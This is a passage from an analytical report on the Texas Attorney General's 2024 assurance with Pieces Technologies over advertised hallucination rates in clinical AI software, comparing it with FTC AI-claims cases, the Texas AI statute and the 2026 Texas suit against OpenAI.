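The new owner has put Pieces' technology to wider use in SmarterNotes, which drafts progress notes and discharge summaries and also prompts doctors to record diagnoses that affect what the hospital is paid. A hallucinated diagnosis in a note could lead to a false bill as well as the wrong treatment. If the assurance still applies, paragraph 19 would require the company to warn customers of any such risk it could reasonably discover.

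The advertising has also changed. In June 2026 SmarterDx's product page, *Capture clinical intelligence in every note*, referred to "minimizing hallucination risks" but gave no hallucination rate, the kind of figure Texas had challenged. The page gave other numbers without defining them or explaining how they were measured. One was "10% faster discharge summaries completed before discharge", which could mean that doctors write the summaries 10% faster or finish 10% more of them before the patient leaves. SmarterDx could argue that paragraph 17 covers only measurements of what the AI writes, not of the time it saves.

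When Smarter Technologies announced the purchase, it promised that "every detail is accurate, complete". Taken literally, this is a stronger claim than 1 error in 100,000 summaries. It contains no metric, so paragraph 17 would not require a definition or a method. But if paragraph 18 binds the new owner, Texas could ask for the evidence for the claim.

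## How Texas and Pieces described the case, and whether it was the first of its kind

Texas and Pieces agreed on the wording of the assurance but described it differently in public. Paxton's office issued its press release on 18 September 2024, four weeks after the filing. By the next day Pieces had accused the office of misrepresenting the agreement, and it told Fierce Healthcare that the release was "wholly inconsistent with" what the two sides had signed.

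### The filing, the press release and the reply

In paragraphs 12 to 15 of the assurance, Texas alleged that Pieces had used its hallucination rates to present its products as "highly accurate", and that these representations "may have violated" the DTPA. Pieces denied that it had broken the law or misstated its hallucination rate. Lawyers for both sides had to accept this text, which probably explains the cautious "may have". Each side also wrote a statement alone, a press release from Texas and a reply from Pieces.

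| Question | Assurance | Texas press release | Pieces' reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did Pieces break the law? | It "may have"; Pieces denies it | Pieces made "deceptive claims" | No |
| Were the figures accurate? | Disputed | "Likely inaccurate" | Yes |
| Was safety at issue? | Not in the allegations | Yes, and the public interest was at risk | No, and no evidence shows any risk |
| How many hospitals? | No number in the allegations | At least four in Texas | No comment |
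| What will hospitals learn? | Customers receive documentation | Pieces will "ensure" that staff understand the limits | No comment |

In its press release, the Texas Attorney General's office made the accusation with varying degrees of certainty. The first paragraph referred to "allegations" of false and misleading statements. In the second, the office wrote without qualification that its investigation found Pieces "made deceptive claims". In the third, it wrote that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and "may have deceived hospitals". The office linked to the agreement but did not mention Pieces' denial in the release, so a reader who did not follow the link would not have known that the company disputed anything.

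Some details changed as others retold the case. WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) reports that Texas contended the representations violated the DTPA, omitting the original "may have". Fox attributed the count of four hospitals to the settlement, but it came from the press release. The HIPAA Journal updated its article to add the company's side.

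### Testing the state's account

Texas published no error count, no measurement of its own and no case of an injured patient. The phrase "likely inaccurate" is a claim about the true error rate that the public has no way to check.

The state could have tested the figure with far less work than Pieces would have needed to prove it. If the true rate of severe errors was 1 in 1,000, a random sample of 5,000 summaries would contain about five of them. If the advertised rate was correct, the chance of finding two or more would be about 1 in 800. A couple of confirmed severe errors in a few thousand summaries would therefore have been strong evidence against Pieces, provided that both sides agreed on what counted as severe. Texas did not say whether its investigators tried anything like this. They may instead have read the company's documentation and concluded that its method could not support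 so low a figure, in which case "unsubstantiated" would have been the better word.

The statement about public safety is reasonable as a claim about risk. A hospital that believes severe errors almost never happen has less reason to have staff check summaries against the record, so an inflated accuracy claim can lead to harm even if the software is no worse than its competitors. But the argument depends on the figure being wrong, which Texas had not shown.

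Texas also overstated what the settlement requires. It announced that Pieces had agreed "to accurately disclose the extent of its products' accuracy", but the company has to explain an accuracy figure only if it advertises one. Texas said Pieces would also ensure that hospital staff understood how far to rely on the software, but the settlement requires the company only to give customers documentation.

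### Testing the company's account

In its reply, which Legal Newsline printed at length, Pieces did not object to either of those overstatements. It complained instead that the assurance does not mention the safety of its products, that it deals only with how the company reports hallucination rates, and that this was "not a financial settlement". Texas had called it a settlement but had not claimed any payment.

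The second complaint is nearly right about the allegations, which plainly focus on the hallucination rates. But Texas also quoted an advertisement that contains no rate, in which Pieces offered to summarise, chart and draft notes for doctors and nurses "so they don't have to". Hogan Lovells lists this slogan among the claims that Texas considered deceptive.

It is wrong about the terms, which cover more than advertised hallucination rates. The ban on misleading claims applies to every feature of every Pieces product, and the company would have to document its products' limitations even if it never advertised a hallucination rate again. Hogan Lovells gives "physical or financial injury from an inaccurate output" as an example of the risks that Pieces has to disclose to customers. A settlement that requires a warning about physical injury to patients deals with safety, whether or not it uses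 the word. WilmerHale quotes a passage describing the products as "meant to be relied on by physicians and other medical staff" who are treating patients.

Pieces also said that the industry has no standard severity scale. That reasonably explains why the company built its own, but it does not answer the allegation, since a company can design a sensible scale and still count badly or count too few summaries. The lack of a standard also strengthens the case for the disclosure Texas obtained, because a hospital that reads "severe" in an advertisement cannot look up the word's meaning anywhere else.

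### Four meanings of "first of its kind"

Paxton's office called the investigation "first-of-its-kind" in the headline of its press release and used the same phrase for the settlement in the text, but did not say what kind it meant. Kelley Drye and Privacy World quoted the phrase and attributed it to Texas. Other law firms paraphrased it, and their versions differ enough that some are true and others doubtful.

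Hogan Lovells made the narrowest claim, calling it a "first-for-Texas" settlement with a generative AI company that uses patient data and sells to healthcare facilities. That seems safe, but Pieces was not the first company Texas pursued under the DTPA over AI of any kind. ACC's *Taking Stock of the Texas AG's New Focus on Privacy* (2025) recounts that the state sued Meta in February 2022 over a Facebook feature that suggested whom to tag in photographs. The feature relied on facial recognition, and Texas brought the case under both the DTPA and a law on biometric data. Meta settled for $1.4 billion in July 2024, two months before the Pieces announcement. That dispute was about consent, not the software's accuracy.

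Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company* makes a broader claim, calling this the first settlement by any state attorney general over deceptive marketing of AI software. That is doubtful because in November 2023 California's attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission settled with CRI Genetics, which sold DNA tests, over claims about the accuracy of its reports. CRI had said it used an AI algorithm to match genetic data, and the commission later listed the case among its actions on AI claims. The company paid California $700,000. Manatt's description is correct only if a DNA report does not count as AI software. Law360 avoided this problem by limiting its claim to generative AI and state consumer protection law.

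Rangel called the agreement the first to address AI after an investigation into the truth of advertised metrics. The CRI Genetics case complicates this claim too, but that company did not sell generative AI. If the claim is limited to generative AI, no earlier case is apparent, and this is probably the most useful sense in which the Pieces settlement was new.

A state had challenged the advertised accuracy of health software before Texas settled with Pieces. In March 2017, New York's attorney general settled with the developers of three health apps. Two of the developers had advertised that their apps could measure heart rate after vigorous exercise using a phone's camera, but had not tested them on people who had just exercised. The three developers paid a combined $30,000 and agreed to disclose more about how they tested their products. In 2024, Texas asked Pieces for much the same disclosure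 but did not seek any payment.

The legal theory wasn't new either. Manatt and Law360 both point out that in April 2024 the Massachusetts attorney general had warned companies that misrepresenting an AI system's reliability would break that state's consumer protection law.

### Federal cases on AI performance

On 25 September 2024, a week after the Texas announcement, the Federal Trade Commission announced five cases about AI. Three were against sellers of online business schemes who had promised buyers large earnings. A fourth was against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. Only the fifth, against DoNotPay, was about how well an AI product worked. Over the next seven months, the commission brought cases more similar to the Texas one against Evolv, which makes security scanners, IntelliVision, which makes facial recognition software, and Workado, which sells a tool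 for detecting text written by AI.

| Company and date of announcement | Advertised claim | What the regulator alleged | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces, September 2024 | Fewer than 1 severe hallucination per 100,000 | The figure was "likely inaccurate" | Explain advertised figures; document risks |
| DoNotPay, September 2024 | A "robot lawyer" could replace a human one | The company had not tested this | $193,000 and notice to past subscribers |
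| Evolv, November 2024 | Scanners detect weapons and ignore harmless items | Scanners missed weapons and flagged harmless items | Some schools could cancel their contracts |
| IntelliVision, December 2024 | Software had no racial or gender bias | The company lacked evidence | No such claims without reliable testing |
| Workado, April 2025 | Detector was 98% accurate | An independent test found 53% on general text | Keep evidence for claims; notify customers |

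Workado's case is the most similar to Pieces'. Both companies advertised a precise accuracy figure, and neither paid anything. But the commission published a competing figure for Workado, so anyone could see how far the claim was from the evidence. It also explained the gap by saying that Workado's model had effectively learned from academic writing, while the company sold it for text of every kind. Workado's claim of 98% accuracy is also much easier to refute than Pieces' claim. In a test of 100 documents, a tool with that accuracy would make about two mistakes, while the independent result corresponds to 47.

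The remedies also differ. The commission ordered Workado to have reliable evidence for any claim about its product's effectiveness, and to keep that evidence in case the commission asked for it. Texas also banned unsubstantiated claims, but it required Pieces either to explain its figures in the advertisement itself, where a buyer could read the explanation before signing a contract, or to submit to an outside audit. Workado's existing customers were to receive a notice about the case, while the Pieces assurance requires no equivalent notice about the 2023 figures.

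Evolv, like Pieces, also sold to institutions. The commission cited the case of a student who was stabbed at school with a seven-inch knife that an Evolv scanner had failed to detect. The commission also obtained the right for certain schools to leave their contracts. Texas described no comparable incident and obtained no such right for the hospitals.

In December 2025, after a change of administration, the commission set aside its order against Rytr, concluding that the complaint had not established a violation and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. Two of the five commissioners had opposed that case from the start, while all five had supported the one against DoNotPay. The DoNotPay order became final in February 2025 and the Workado order in August 2025, both under the new administration. The difference makes sense, because the Rytr case was about what users might do with the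 company's tool, while the Workado case, like the one against Pieces, was about what a company had said about its own product.

### The Texas AI statute

Texas had no general law on AI when it settled with Pieces. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on 1 January 2026. Most of its prohibitions cover deliberate misuse, such as building an AI system to encourage self-harm or discriminate unlawfully. The act contains no rule on advertised accuracy, so the DTPA is still the obvious law for a case like this.

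The act requires a healthcare provider that uses AI in connection with a patient's care to tell the patient or the patient's representative by the time treatment begins, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. The legislature put this duty in a section that otherwise applies to government agencies, which leaves some room to argue about whether it covers private hospitals. If it does, a hospital that uses AI summaries would probably have to tell patients that AI was involved, but not how often it makes mistakes.

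A separate Texas law, in force since September 2025, addresses errors more directly. Doctors and other practitioners who use AI for diagnosis, including recommendations based on a patient's record, must review the records the AI creates and tell patients they are using it. A handoff summary may or may not count as diagnostic. One that only recounts the patient's week in hospital may not, but one that suggests a diagnosis would be harder to exclude.

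The AI act also lets the attorney general, after a complaint, demand a description of a system's training data, the metrics its developer uses to evaluate it and its known limitations. This power would have been useful in 2024. Pieces must give its customers much of the same information under paragraph 19. The act gives a company 60 days to correct a violation before the state can sue. Penalties run from $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that the company could have corrected but did not, and from $80,000 to $200,000 for one that it could not correct. The DTPA's maximum of $10,000 is lower, but the state does not have to give a company 60 days to fix a deceptive advertisement.

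### The suit against OpenAI

Texas brought a much larger DTPA case on 23 October 2026, when it sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in Collin County. Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026) describes two counts, one under the DTPA and one under a state law on children's online safety. Most of the allegations concern self-harm, violence and minors. The allegation that ChatGPT "functions unreliably while falsely representing that reliability" is close to the Pieces case.

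The state wants far more from OpenAI than it got from Pieces. It is asking for up to $10,000 per violation, the surrender of assets and a jury trial. It also wants a court order that would stop OpenAI from releasing any new model in Texas until a court-approved independent evaluator has reviewed its safeguards. Pieces could choose whether to have an outside audit, but OpenAI's review would be mandatory, and a bad one would keep the model off the market.

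Texas also uses stronger language against OpenAI, accusing it of "a web of deceit", where the Pieces assurance used the phrase "may have violated". The stronger language is typical of the state's recent suits against technology companies. Law360's *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos* (2026) quotes the state calling Hisense's televisions "Chinese-sponsored surveillance devices". The difference in wording shows little about the relative strength of the evidence, because a plaintiff doesn't need the defendant's consent to what it writes in a petition.

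OpenAI told Smalley that it works with experts to reduce risks and improve ChatGPT's safeguards. No court had ruled on the claims when the first reports appeared. The suit also has a political setting that the Pieces case lacked. Klibanoff (2026) noted in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* that Paxton was running for the US Senate with the financial support of Elon Musk, whose AI company competes with OpenAI.

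The coverage does not connect the suit to Pieces. Bot Mutiny's summary of the petition describes several incidents that Texas relies on, including a teenager's death and two mass shootings, but not the 2024 settlement. Smalley and Klibanoff do not mention Pieces either. These are summaries, so the petition could still cite the settlement in passing.

Florida's case against OpenAI is a more likely model. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June, also names Altman personally, along with several OpenAI companies. Ashley Keller, one of Texas's outside lawyers, also represents Florida, according to Keller Postman's *Florida Files First-in-the-Nation Lawsuit Against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. Keller's firm previously represented Texas in the facial recognition case against Meta.
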